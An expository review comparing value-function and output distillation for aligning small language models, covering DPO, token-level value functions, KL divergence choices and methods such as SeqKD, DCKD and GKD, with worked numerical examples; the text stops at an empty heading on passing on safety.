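# Distilling a teacher's value function or only its outputs: which aligns a student model better?

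## The question and the concepts it needs

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on signals computed by another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers use distillation with large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, to pass on knowledge, reasoning skill and manner. They can also use it to pass on alignment, which in this research means only the behaviour a model learns from training on judgements about which of two answers is better.

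A teacher with that training can give the student outputs to copy, or it can give estimates of how good a finished or partial answer is, which the student uses as scores. The question is which of the two leaves a small student better aligned.

### Why a small model might need a teacher

Small models often gain little from direct training on preferences. In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) applied the same preference training method, DPO, to models of several sizes and compared their MT-Bench scores before and after. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and a strong language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), gained 0.34 points. A model with 1.8 billion parameters gained 0.07, and one with 500 million lost 0.02.

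Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. A small network may lack the capacity to capture fine distinctions in human feedback, so it overfits. The feedback also gives a weak learner little information, because each whole answer gets a single verdict.

The pattern is less tidy than those three figures suggest, and model size alone does not predict the gain. A change of 0.02 over 160 graded replies is about three grade points in total, which is hard to tell from noise. LLaMA-2-7B is about as large as Mistral-7B, yet in the same experiments it gained only 0.03 from the same preference data (and 0.25 from a different set). Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, also found no consistent advantage for size. With one dataset, DPO added 0.14 for a one-billion-parameter model and 0.16 for an eight-billion-parameter model; with another, it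 added 0.34 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger.

A gap between student and teacher remains in both sets of experiments. After DPO, the one-billion-parameter model of Kwon and colleagues scored 3.70, and its eight-billion-parameter teacher scored 5.74. Nobody expects a small model to close a gap of that size, much of which reflects knowledge and fluency, but a teacher could help narrow it.

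Output distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's text or its next-token probabilities. Value distillation trains the student with the teacher's estimates of how good a piece of text or a choice of token is. "Value" here means expected future reward, whatever that reward favors, not moral values. Two examples of value distillation, both from 2025, are Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), which adds the teacher's estimate for each partial answer to the student's preference training, and Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment (ADPA), which scores each possible next token by how far preference training raised or lowered its probability in the teacher.

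Kwon and colleagues argue for value signals, saying that a student that copies behaviour without learning the reward behind it generalises poorly and makes errors that compound. They take this argument from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward from behaviour. They add that pulling a student towards its teacher can work against the human preferences in the training data where the teacher departs from them. Because the teacher's behaviour is already the product of a reward, a student that copied it perfectly would not need the reward itself. The question needs experiments because small students copy imperfectly.

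### From preference pairs to DPO

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. In the early datasets, human annotators chose the preferred answer. In most of the popular datasets today, a frontier language model chooses it, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

To turn choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

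P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change it. One therefore cannot tell from preference pairs whether both answers were good or both were poor.

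A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and a finished answer. Its training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then adjust the language model so that its own answers score highly:

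maximise (average reward of the model's answers) − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. KL divergence, defined below, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes the difference. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. Without it, the language model drifts towards strange answers that score well for bad reasons, or towards repeating one high-scoring answer.

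Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the problem above. The best model π takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

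π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Now put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both carry the same Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities the two models can supply:

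L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, the loss falls only to 0.66 with β = 0.05, the setting Gao and colleagues used for their teachers. Training therefore keeps pushing the two probabilities apart well beyond that point. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

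DPO is simple and needs little compute, but it has weaknesses that a teacher might repair. Each pair records which answer was preferred but not how strongly, so a narrow preference and an overwhelming one count the same. The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. Lambert describes how in practice the probabilities of both often fall, the rejected one faster, and the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. The answers also usually come from other models, so the student may train on text it would never write.

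### Text as a sequence of decisions

Standard RLHF treats a whole answer as one action that earns one reward. Value functions need a finer description that treats writing as a series of choices. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far. The action a is the next token, and taking it appends that token to the text. The policy is the model's rule for choosing actions, given by its next-token probabilities. The reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer, and developers do not discount it for the delay. DPO's original derivation used the whole-answer view, but *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same loss follows from the token-by-token view. TVKD and ADPA both build on that result.

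Three quantities describe how well a partial answer is going:

- The state value V(s) is the reward that the policy can expect if it continues from s.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if the next token is a and it then continues as usual.
- The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better token a is than what the policy achieves from s on average.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", has written "The capital of Australia is", and is choosing between three tokens to come next. A good finished answer earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. The numbers are invented.

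| Next token | Probability | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.28 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.52 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.12 |

The state value is the average of Q, weighted by probability: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.62. Q for "Sydney" is small but not zero because the model occasionally corrects itself in the next clause. Because the reward comes only at the end, Q for "Canberra" is also the state value of the longer text "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and a token's advantage is the change in V that it causes. The advantages can therefore identify the word that made an answer bad, which a single score for the finished answer could not do.

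All three quantities depend on the policy. If a stronger model chose "Canberra" 95% of the time, "Sydney" 4% and "a" 1%, and continued equally well afterwards, its state value at the same point would be 0.86 and its advantage for "Canberra" would be only 0.04. A teacher's value function therefore predicts how well the teacher would finish the answer, which may be a poor guide to how well the student would.

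A value function also differs from a reward model, though both can be language models that output a number. A reward model scores a finished answer, regardless of its source. A value function predicts that score from a partial answer, and the prediction depends on which model will complete it.

Definitions of Q and V vary between papers. Gao and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the future rewards that make up V. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues also put a reference-model term inside Q. For the best policy, Q − V therefore equals β times the log-ratio in Gao's version, meaning the logarithm of the trained model's probability for a token over the reference model's probability for it. In Rafailov's version, it equals β times the plain log-probability. Using one paper's formula with the other's definitions will give the wrong signal.

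### Copying a distribution, and on whose text

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and output distillation often trains the student to bring its probabilities close to the teacher's. KL divergence is the usual measure of how far apart they are. For two distributions P and R, it is the sum of P × log(P/R) over all outcomes. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and swapping P and R can change its value. Forward KL uses the teacher's distribution as P, so it averages over what the teacher would write, while reverse KL uses the student's and averages over what the student would write.

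The choice matters only when a student cannot match its teacher exactly, since both measures are zero at an exact match. Suppose a teacher has two good replies to a prompt, each with probability 0.49, and a bad reply with probability 0.02. One student spreads probability more evenly and gives the replies 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Another has learned only one good reply and gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

Forward KL is 0.42 for the student that spreads its probability widely and 1.58 for the narrow student, so it favours the first, which answers badly 40% of the time. Reverse KL is 0.90 for the spread-out student and 0.63 for the narrow one, so it favours the narrow one. Forward KL penalises a student for leaving out anything the teacher does, while reverse KL penalises it for doing anything the teacher would avoid. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026)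 illustrates the same effect with curves. When a student that can form only one peak is fitted to a teacher with two, it covers both peaks and the empty space between them under forward KL, and settles on one peak under reverse KL.

Distillation also requires choosing which text to compare the student and teacher on. Training is on-policy when the student learns from text it has just written, and off-policy when the text comes from another source, such as the teacher, a human or an old dataset. A deployed student continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes, and a teacher's polished answers contain few examples of how to continue after such mistakes.

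The term "on-policy" is used loosely. Song and Zheng reserve it for text from the current student and use "offline" for learning from a fixed collection. Lambert notes that in preference training people also apply "on-policy" to text that the model wrote before that training began. ADPA is an in-between case, in which the student writes one batch of answers in advance and then trains on it. Gao and colleagues call this on-policy, but by the stricter standard the batch no longer comes from the current student after the first update.

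### What "better aligned" means in these experiments

Most of the results that bear on the question come down to three kinds of score.

One measure is the average score from a reward model. Gao and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues use the public reward model FsfairX to choose which saved version of each student to keep. Kwon and colleagues also report FsfairX scores on separate test prompts as a result. The comparison between methods is fair because all of them went through the same selection, but that selection makes every student look better on this measure than on others.

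Another measure is the win rate. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, a language model compares two answers to each instruction and picks the better one. The win rate depends on the opponent, which in both papers is a student trained with ADPA. ADPA therefore scores 50% by construction, and a model that scores 40% does worse than ADPA but isn't necessarily weak in general.

The remaining score, the MT-Bench grade, depends on which model does the grading. Gao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4, and Kwon and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They report 3.40 and 3.70 respectively for the same small model after DPO on the same dataset. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods, so scores can be safely compared only within one paper. Both papers also use the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, mainly to check that a student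 has not lost other abilities.

Automated judges also have known biases. Preference training tends to make answers longer and more heavily formatted, and Lambert describes a series of papers whose small models beat GPT-4 on chat benchmarks of this kind but attracted few users. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found no correlation between judges' verdicts and more concrete tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following; the judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy or safety. The scores are also noisy. Among 14 benchmarks for which Lambert reports the spread between repeated runs of the same model, AlpacaEval had the second largest, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with 0.22 for MMLU, a standard knowledge test.

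The larger omissions are behaviours that the evaluations did not test. A student that explained how to make a poison would lose nothing on MT-Bench, which has no such question. These scores also would not reveal over-refusal, such as refusing harmless medical questions because they mention drugs. Part of the training data also favours helpfulness, because Gao and colleagues chose the winner of each pair in HelpSteer2, one of the two preference datasets in both papers, by its helpfulness rating alone. The lack of tests on unfamiliar prompts is the hardest gap to justify, because better generalisation is a large part of what value signals are supposed to offer. Kwon and colleagues computed their reward-model scores on held-out prompts from the same two datasets that supplied the training pairs, and the chat benchmarks consist of ordinary requests.

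## What the teacher's outputs reveal and what they leave out

If preference training has brought the teacher to the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, its next-token probabilities and those of its reference model together determine the advantage of every token. They also determine the value of every partial answer, up to one constant per prompt. In this ideal case, value distillation needs very little information beyond the teacher's outputs, and training a student to copy the teacher's probabilities in one particular way amounts to maximising the teacher's reward. Real teachers fall short of the optimum, and most training procedures copy in other ways. Either departure from the ideal case could lead to a difference between value distillation and output distillation.

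### From probabilities to values

Take one state s and suppose the action values Q(s, a) are known. They include the KL penalties on later tokens but not the penalty on a itself. The best next-token probabilities at s maximise the average of Q minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This is the whole-answer problem behind DPO with tokens in place of answers, and its solution has the same shape:

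π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β) / exp(V(s)/β)

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

V(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. It is also the best total that any policy can expect from s onward, counting reward minus penalties. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, prove this result for language models treated as token-by-token decision-makers. Taking logarithms gives the identity that ADPA relies on:

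β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Under the policy, the advantages defined here average to β times the KL divergence at s, because V includes the penalty for the current token and Q does not. The advantages in the Canberra table averaged to zero.

If the reward arrives only with the last token, Q(s, a) is again the value of the longer text s′ that results from adding a, and the identity becomes

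β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = V(s′) − V(s)

So the log-ratio of a token is the change in value that the token causes, divided by β. Adding up these changes from the prompt x onward gives the value of any partial answer:

V(s) = V(x) + β × (sum of the log-ratios of the tokens written so far)

For a finished answer, the reward replaces V(s), and the formula becomes the one DPO starts from, with V(x) = β log Z(x).

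Anyone who can run both models and knows β can therefore compute the teacher's value function, except for the unknown V(x), by adding up the log-ratios and multiplying by β. V(x) is the same for every partial answer to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to that prompt but not when comparing answers to different prompts. The log-ratios therefore cannot show whether the teacher's value is higher for one prompt than for another. β sets the scale. If it is 0.05, a token that preference training made twice as likely has an advantage of 0.035.

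### A two-token example

Suppose every answer has two tokens, the first A or B and the second c or d. The reward is 2 for Ac, 0 for Ad, and 1 for both Bc and Bd. The reference model chooses each token with probability one half, and β is 1.

The calculation runs backwards from the end:

- V(A) = log(½e² + ½e⁰) = log 4.195 = 1.434
- V(B) = log(½e¹ + ½e¹) = 1
- V(start) = log(½ × 4.195 + ½ × 2.718) = log 3.456 = 1.240

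The teacher picks A with probability ½ × 4.195 / 3.456 = 0.607, and after A it picks c with probability ½ × 7.389 / 4.195 = 0.881. In the table, Q − V comes from the rewards and the log-ratio comes only from the probabilities.

| Text so far | Next token | Q | Q − V | Teacher's probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 1.434 | 0.194 | 0.607 | 0.194 |
| (start) | B | 1.000 | −0.240 | 0.393 | −0.240 |
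| A | c | 2.000 | 0.566 | 0.881 | 0.566 |
| A | d | 0.000 | −1.434 | 0.119 | −1.434 |
| B | c or d | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

The two columns agree. The log-ratios of Ac add up to 0.760, those of Ad to −1.240, and those of either answer beginning with B to −0.240. An observer with only the probabilities could work out that Ac is worth 1 more than Bc and 2 more than Ad, but not whether the reward for Ac was 2 or 102.

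The teacher earns an average reward of 1.762 after A. V(A) is 0.328 lower because it includes the penalty for choosing c more often than the reference model does.

Recovering V depends on the assumption that reward comes only at the end. If the teacher's trainers had instead given a reward of 0.194 for writing A or −0.240 for writing B, and then 0.566 for c or −1.434 for d after A, the teacher would have exactly the same probabilities. But the value of every state would be zero, because each token would already have received its full reward. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, covers the general case, where tokens can receive rewards r(s, a) along the way. The log-ratio times β then equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), and only this sum is visible. The paper proves that moving reward between the tokens of an answer this way changes neither the best policy nor the preferences that the Bradley-Terry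 model predicts, so more preference data would not help distinguish the two reward schemes.

### Outputs without the reference model

Without the reference model, much less is recoverable. The identity can be rearranged to show what goes into the teacher's probabilities:

β log π*(a | s) = β log π_ref(a | s) + Q(s, a) − V(s)

The first term on the right is habit, and the rest is reward. In the example, the teacher would be the same if all four answers earned the same reward and the reference model already chose A 60.7% of the time and c after A 88.1% of the time. The teacher's outputs alone do not show whether its choices came from habit or reward. The habit term is large in ordinary text, where a word such as "the" is often probable because of grammar, whatever the annotators preferred.

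The log-ratio removes the habits. This gives a value method something that plain copying lacks, but it requires a second model, which developers do not always have. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) could not obtain one 30-billion-parameter teacher as it was before reinforcement learning, so they had to test their correction for habits with a smaller teacher they had trained themselves. Removing the habits is also not always desirable, since a large reference model usually has knowledge and fluency that a small student could use.

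The teacher's outputs are enough if the reference model is uniform, as in the two-token example, where every log-ratio is the teacher's log-probability plus 0.693. *CAST* (2026) uses this fact to train language-model agents with game solvers as teachers. The solver's objective rewards randomness, which is equivalent to penalizing departures from a uniform reference, so the advantage of a move is a constant times the log of the solver's probability for it.

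*Beyond RLHF* (2025) also does without a reference model, by assuming that people choose between two answers in proportion to the ideal model's probabilities for them, each raised to some power. The reward is then a multiple of the ideal model's log-probability for the answer. This works as a definition of the ideal model, but an existing teacher's log-probabilities would be a poor guide to quality, because each added token lowers an answer's probability even when it improves the answer.

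### Why raw logits do not fix a state value

There appears to be a shortcut that needs neither the reference model nor a running total. Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues, whose Q includes the reference-model term but whose V is the same, write the best policy as

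π*(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/β)

The teacher's next-token probabilities are a softmax of its logits, so the logits can be read as Q, with β acting as a temperature. V would then be the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits (the "log-sum-exp"), which can be computed from a single pass through the teacher. Kwon and colleagues adopt this reading for TVKD.

Rafailov and colleagues support the identification by proving that every reward function has exactly one optimal Q, and that every Q is optimal for exactly one reward function. They work backwards from the final token, which is possible because a text never returns to an earlier state. The logits of any language model are therefore the optimal Q for some reward. That reward need not be the one the teacher's trainers intended, and Rafailov and colleagues note that it may not be well-behaved.

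Probabilities determine logits only up to a common shift, a standard fact given in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and other work. Adding a constant C(s) to every logit at state s multiplies each exponential and their sum by exp(C(s)), so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same. The DPO loss also stays the same, because it depends on the logits only through the probabilities. But the log-sum-exp rises by C(s), so it can't be recovered from the probabilities alone.

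In the example, logits of 2 and 0 for c and d after A give the right probabilities and a log-sum-exp of 2.127. Logits of 0 and 0 after B also give the right probabilities, with a log-sum-exp of 0.693, so A correctly looks better than B. But logits of 3 and 3 after B give the same probabilities with a log-sum-exp of 3.693, which makes B look better. The running total of log-ratios is 0.434 higher for A in both cases.

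DPO training does not determine the overall level of a model's logits, because it does not push them up or down together. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the slope of the loss for each logit. The slope is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability for a token in the preferred answer, and to minus the token's probability for every other token in the vocabulary, so the slopes add up to zero. The overall level can still move as a side effect, since all the logits depend on the same network weights.

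Pre-training sometimes constrains the log-sum-exp of the logits, for reasons unrelated to reward. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the open language model OLMo 2 was trained with an added loss term, the z-loss, to keep the logits from growing too large. The term is 10⁻⁴ × log²Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated logits. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) confirms that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the ordinary training loss unchanged but changes the z-loss. The z-loss therefore pushes the log-sum-exp toward zero at every state, however good or bad the text is.

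Clavier and colleagues describe a simple test that ordinary logits fail. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal, so a correct Q-function would need no adjustment and would satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value before a token equals the reward for that token plus the value after it, less any penalty. The reference model's raw logits don't satisfy this equation, because their log-sum-exp changes from one token to the next even though every reward is zero. Clavier and colleagues therefore train with a loss that measures all logits relative to the reference model's and includes a term, absent from DPO, that enforces the equation.

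*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) makes the weaker but safe claim that logits equal Q plus an unknown shift that depends only on the state, so they rank the possible next tokens correctly. To use the log-sum-exp as a value function, the paper adds a hypothesis it calls value dominance. Rafailov and colleagues can ignore the shift because it does not affect the policy or its preferences. But a student trained on V receives the shift as part of its signal, and whether this does harm depends on how the student's loss uses V.

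### Copying outputs as reward maximisation

Output distillation with reverse KL, on text that the student writes, turns out to be a form of reward maximisation. Let π be the student and π* an optimal teacher. By definition,

KL(π ‖ π*) = average over the student's answers of [log π(y | x) − log π*(y | x)]

The earlier identity for finished answers says that log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + (r(x, y) − V(x))/β. Substituting this and multiplying by β gives

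β KL(π ‖ π*) = V(x) − [average reward of the student's answers − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

The expression in square brackets is the RLHF objective, with the teacher's reward and reference model. Because V(x) does not depend on the student, any change that lowers the student's reverse KL from the teacher by some amount raises the RLHF objective by β times that amount.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this equivalence, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states it as an exact identity. The identity holds for every student, including one too small to match the teacher, so among the students a given network can represent, the same one is best under both objectives.

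Three possible students in the two-token example illustrate the point.

| Student | Average reward | KL to reference | Reward minus KL | Reverse KL to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the teacher | 1.462 | 0.222 | 1.240 | 0.000 |
| Identical to the reference | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.240 |
| Always writes Ac | 2.000 | 1.386 | 0.614 | 0.626 |

The last two columns add up to V(start) = 1.240 in every row. The student that always writes the best answer comes last on both measures, because with β = 1 the penalty for losing the reference model's variety outweighs the extra reward.

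Yang and colleagues drop the assumption that the teacher is optimal. They insert an arbitrary third model into the reverse KL by adding and subtracting its log-probability. The objective can then be read as a reward (the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the third model's) minus the student's KL divergence from the third model. This holds for any third model because its terms cancel, but the reward matches the one behind the teacher's training only if the third model is the teacher's own reference and the teacher is close to optimal.

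Their experiments fit the theory in a setting that should suit it. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model by minimizing reverse KL on the copy's own text. The student's average accuracy on four competition tests rose from 15.4% to 46.5%, compared with 46.0% for the teacher. On programming, a student taught by a similar specialist improved from 52.4% to 60.8%, compared with 61.2% for its teacher. The students recovered almost all of the improvement their teachers had gained from the reward, without receiving a separate value signal. However, they had the same size and starting weights as their teachers, which is impossible when a small student learns from a large teacher, and the reward was for correctness, not human preference.

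Much of the difference between distilling "outputs" and distilling "values" therefore lies in how the student is trained rather than in the information the teacher provides. A student that copies stored teacher text with forward KL and one that maximises the teacher's log-ratio on its own text differ in the direction of the divergence, whose text they learn from, and which model the penalty ties them to. If the second student is better aligned, any of these differences could be the reason.

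### Where the equivalence fails

The proof assumes an optimal teacher, but no real teacher is optimal, because DPO makes a limited number of passes over a limited set of pairs. The log-ratio is still the advantage of some reward, but that reward may differ from what the annotators wanted. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), which uses the log-ratio as a training signal, explicitly does not assume that the teacher is optimal.

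There is some evidence that the signal is meaningful anyway. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at the altered words, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. The researchers describe this check as qualitative, and it covers only a few examples.

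They also searched for the summaries to which the trained model gave the highest probability, keeping several candidate texts at each step. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more lowered the win rate again and made the summaries far longer, because the harder search found text that the implicit reward wrongly scored highly.

A teacher's scores may be least reliable on text it would never write. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a four-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's answers ran into the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers hit the limit, and none were repetitive. Before training, the teacher's token-by-token scores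 already favoured overlong, repetitive answers among those the student produced. The student learned to write text that the teacher scored highly but rarely wrote itself.

Changing the anchor, which is the model in the KL penalty, changes the target even if the teacher is perfect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rewards the student with the teacher's log-ratio but penalises distance from the student's starting point. The best student then has probabilities proportional to its starting probabilities times the teacher's ratio. Suppose that in the two-token example a student starts by choosing A 20% of the time and c or d at random. Copying the teacher by reverse KL raises the probability of A to 0.607, while maximising the same reward with the student's starting point as anchor raises it only to 0.278. The second student learns what preference training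 changed in the teacher and otherwise keeps its starting behaviour. In line with this, the paper reports that the student can improve without its most probable tokens becoming more like the teacher's.

Reverse KL keeps the balance between reward and penalty that produced the teacher. Reward extrapolation gives the reward more weight, so it aims at a target beyond the teacher. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) point out in *D²-OPD* that, for an optimal teacher, this moves probability towards tokens with higher Q.

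The text must also come from the current student, because the proof averages over the student's answers. In stored text, how often each state appears depends on the text's author. These frequencies don't change the final result for a student that can match the teacher at every state, but a student that can't will use its capacity on states it may rarely reach.

Even training on fresh student text usually departs from the proof. The full gradient of reverse KL includes the effect of each token on later disagreement between student and teacher. Yang and colleagues note that current practice drops the terms for that later disagreement and adjusts each token according to the disagreement at that token alone. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the result a biased substitute for the full objective, though a much less noisy one.

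*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) shows that the later terms have the same effect as shifting the teacher's probabilities towards tokens after which the student already agrees with the teacher. In the two-token example, while the student still chooses between c and d at random, its target for A would be 0.5 instead of 0.607, because A is worth no more than B until the student can choose well after it. The token-by-token version leaves out this shift, and the teacher's value function would not restore it, because V(A) = 1.434 is the value when the teacher writes the next token.

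## Distilling outputs: procedures, results and failures

Methods of output distillation differ mainly in how much access to the teacher they need. The least demanding needs only the teacher's text, while the most demanding keeps the teacher running throughout training to score whatever the student writes.

| Method | Text the student trains on | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The teacher's answers | Text only |
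| VanillaKD | Answers from a fixed dataset | Next-token probabilities |
| DCKD | Preferred and rejected answers from a fixed dataset | Next-token probabilities |
| GKD and later on-policy methods | The student's own new answers, sometimes mixed with fixed ones | Probabilities on the student's text, for as long as training lasts |

### Training on the teacher's text

In sequence-level knowledge distillation, or SeqKD, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on those answers as if a human had written them. Song and Zheng trace the idea to work by Kim and Rush in 2016. The loss is the ordinary one for predicting the next token:

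L_SeqKD = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), where the teacher wrote the answer y

Here π_θ is the student, y_t is token t of the answer, and y_<t is everything before it. The developer needs only access to a commercial chat service, not the teacher's probabilities or weights, and the two models can split text into tokens differently.

Averaged over many teacher answers, this loss equals the forward KL divergence between teacher and student over whole answers, plus a term that does not depend on the student. SeqKD therefore has the same ideal student as training to match the teacher's exact probabilities on its own text, but each answer carries less detail. The stronger model in the Canberra example answered "Sydney" 4% of the time. A student trained on its answers would see "Sydney" about once in 25 answers, while a student trained on its probabilities would see the 4% every time.

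A student can also copy a teacher's style closely without gaining its competence, as in earlier work that Song and Zheng cite. Automated judges could easily miss this failure, since Feuer and colleagues found that they give style more weight than accuracy.

### Matching probabilities on fixed answers

VanillaKD uses the teacher's full probabilities. The student reads an answer from a dataset and, at each position, compares its own next-token probabilities with the teacher's. Writing s_t for the prompt plus the tokens before position t, and |y| for the length of the answer, the loss is

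L_VanillaKD = (1/|y|) Σ_t [ −log π_θ(y_t | s_t) + α KL(π_T(· | s_t) ‖ π_θ(· | s_t)) ]

The first term trains the student on the answer. The second moves the student's probabilities closer to those of the teacher, π_T, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The teacher's probabilities show how it ranks the alternatives at every step, including those it would rarely choose.

However, the developer must be able to read the teacher's probabilities, and in the basic version both models must share a vocabulary. The probabilities can also take up a lot of storage. Qwen3, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so storing a two-byte probability for each takes about 300 kilobytes per token of text. Developers can store probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or run the teacher during training and store none.

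When the dataset consists of preference pairs, the usual version trains only on the preferred answers. Gao and colleagues saw this as a waste of the rejected ones and proposed Dual-Constrained Knowledge Distillation (DCKD) as a baseline for their own work. They first train the teacher with DPO, then match its probabilities on both answers in each pair:

L_DCKD = L_SFT(y_w) + α (KL_w + KL_l)

KL_w = Σ_t KL(π_dpo(· | x, y_w,<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y_w,<t))

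L_SFT(y_w) is the next-token loss on the preferred answer, π_dpo is the DPO-trained teacher, and KL_l is the same sum as KL_w, but over the rejected answer.

The KL_l term trains the student to continue as the teacher would from each point in a rejected answer, not to reproduce that answer. If the rejected answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the student learns that the teacher would probably have written "Canberra", and how the teacher would continue after "Sydney". This gives the student some practice in recovering from errors, although the errors are those of whichever model wrote the dataset.

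The loss does not contrast the two answers either. Both KL terms have the same sign and weight, so swapping the labels of a pair would leave their sum unchanged. Only L_SFT uses the label directly, so the student must learn anything else about the preference from the teacher's probabilities. Gao and colleagues name this missing contrast as DCKD's main limitation and report better scores for ADPA.

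### Matching probabilities on the student's own answers

Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD) and later on-policy methods let the student write the training text. The student answers a prompt, the teacher gives its probabilities at every position of that answer, and the student moves towards them:

L_on-policy = average over the student's answers of Σ_t D(π_T(· | s_t), π_θ(· | s_t))

The divergence D can be forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture. GKD lets the developer choose it, along with the share of training text that comes from the student. A cheaper variant looks only at the tokens the student actually chose and scores each one with

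r_t = log(π_T(y_t | s_t) / π_θ(y_t | s_t))

The student becomes more likely to choose a token with a positive score and less likely to choose one with a negative score. This method needs one number per token from the teacher, but the teacher must score fresh text throughout training.

The main argument for querying the teacher about the student's own text comes from research on imitation learning that predates language models. Suppose a student trained on a teacher's text makes one error per 10,000 tokens on such text, and that after an error, the text is so unlike its training data that it gets every later token wrong. In this worst case, a 500-token answer would contain about 12 wrong tokens on average, and that number grows with the square of the answer's length. A student that recovered immediately would average 0.05 wrong tokens. Song and Zheng note that querying the teacher about the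 student's own text helps only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes and the student can learn what the teacher shows it.

Another weakness of the variant that needs less compute is that a negative score discourages a token without indicating what the student should write instead. Song and Zheng explain that lowering one token's logit raises the probabilities of the others in proportion to their current values. If the student writes "Sydney" and gives "Canberra" a probability of one in 10,000, the correction barely raises the probability of "Canberra".

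### Passing on safety

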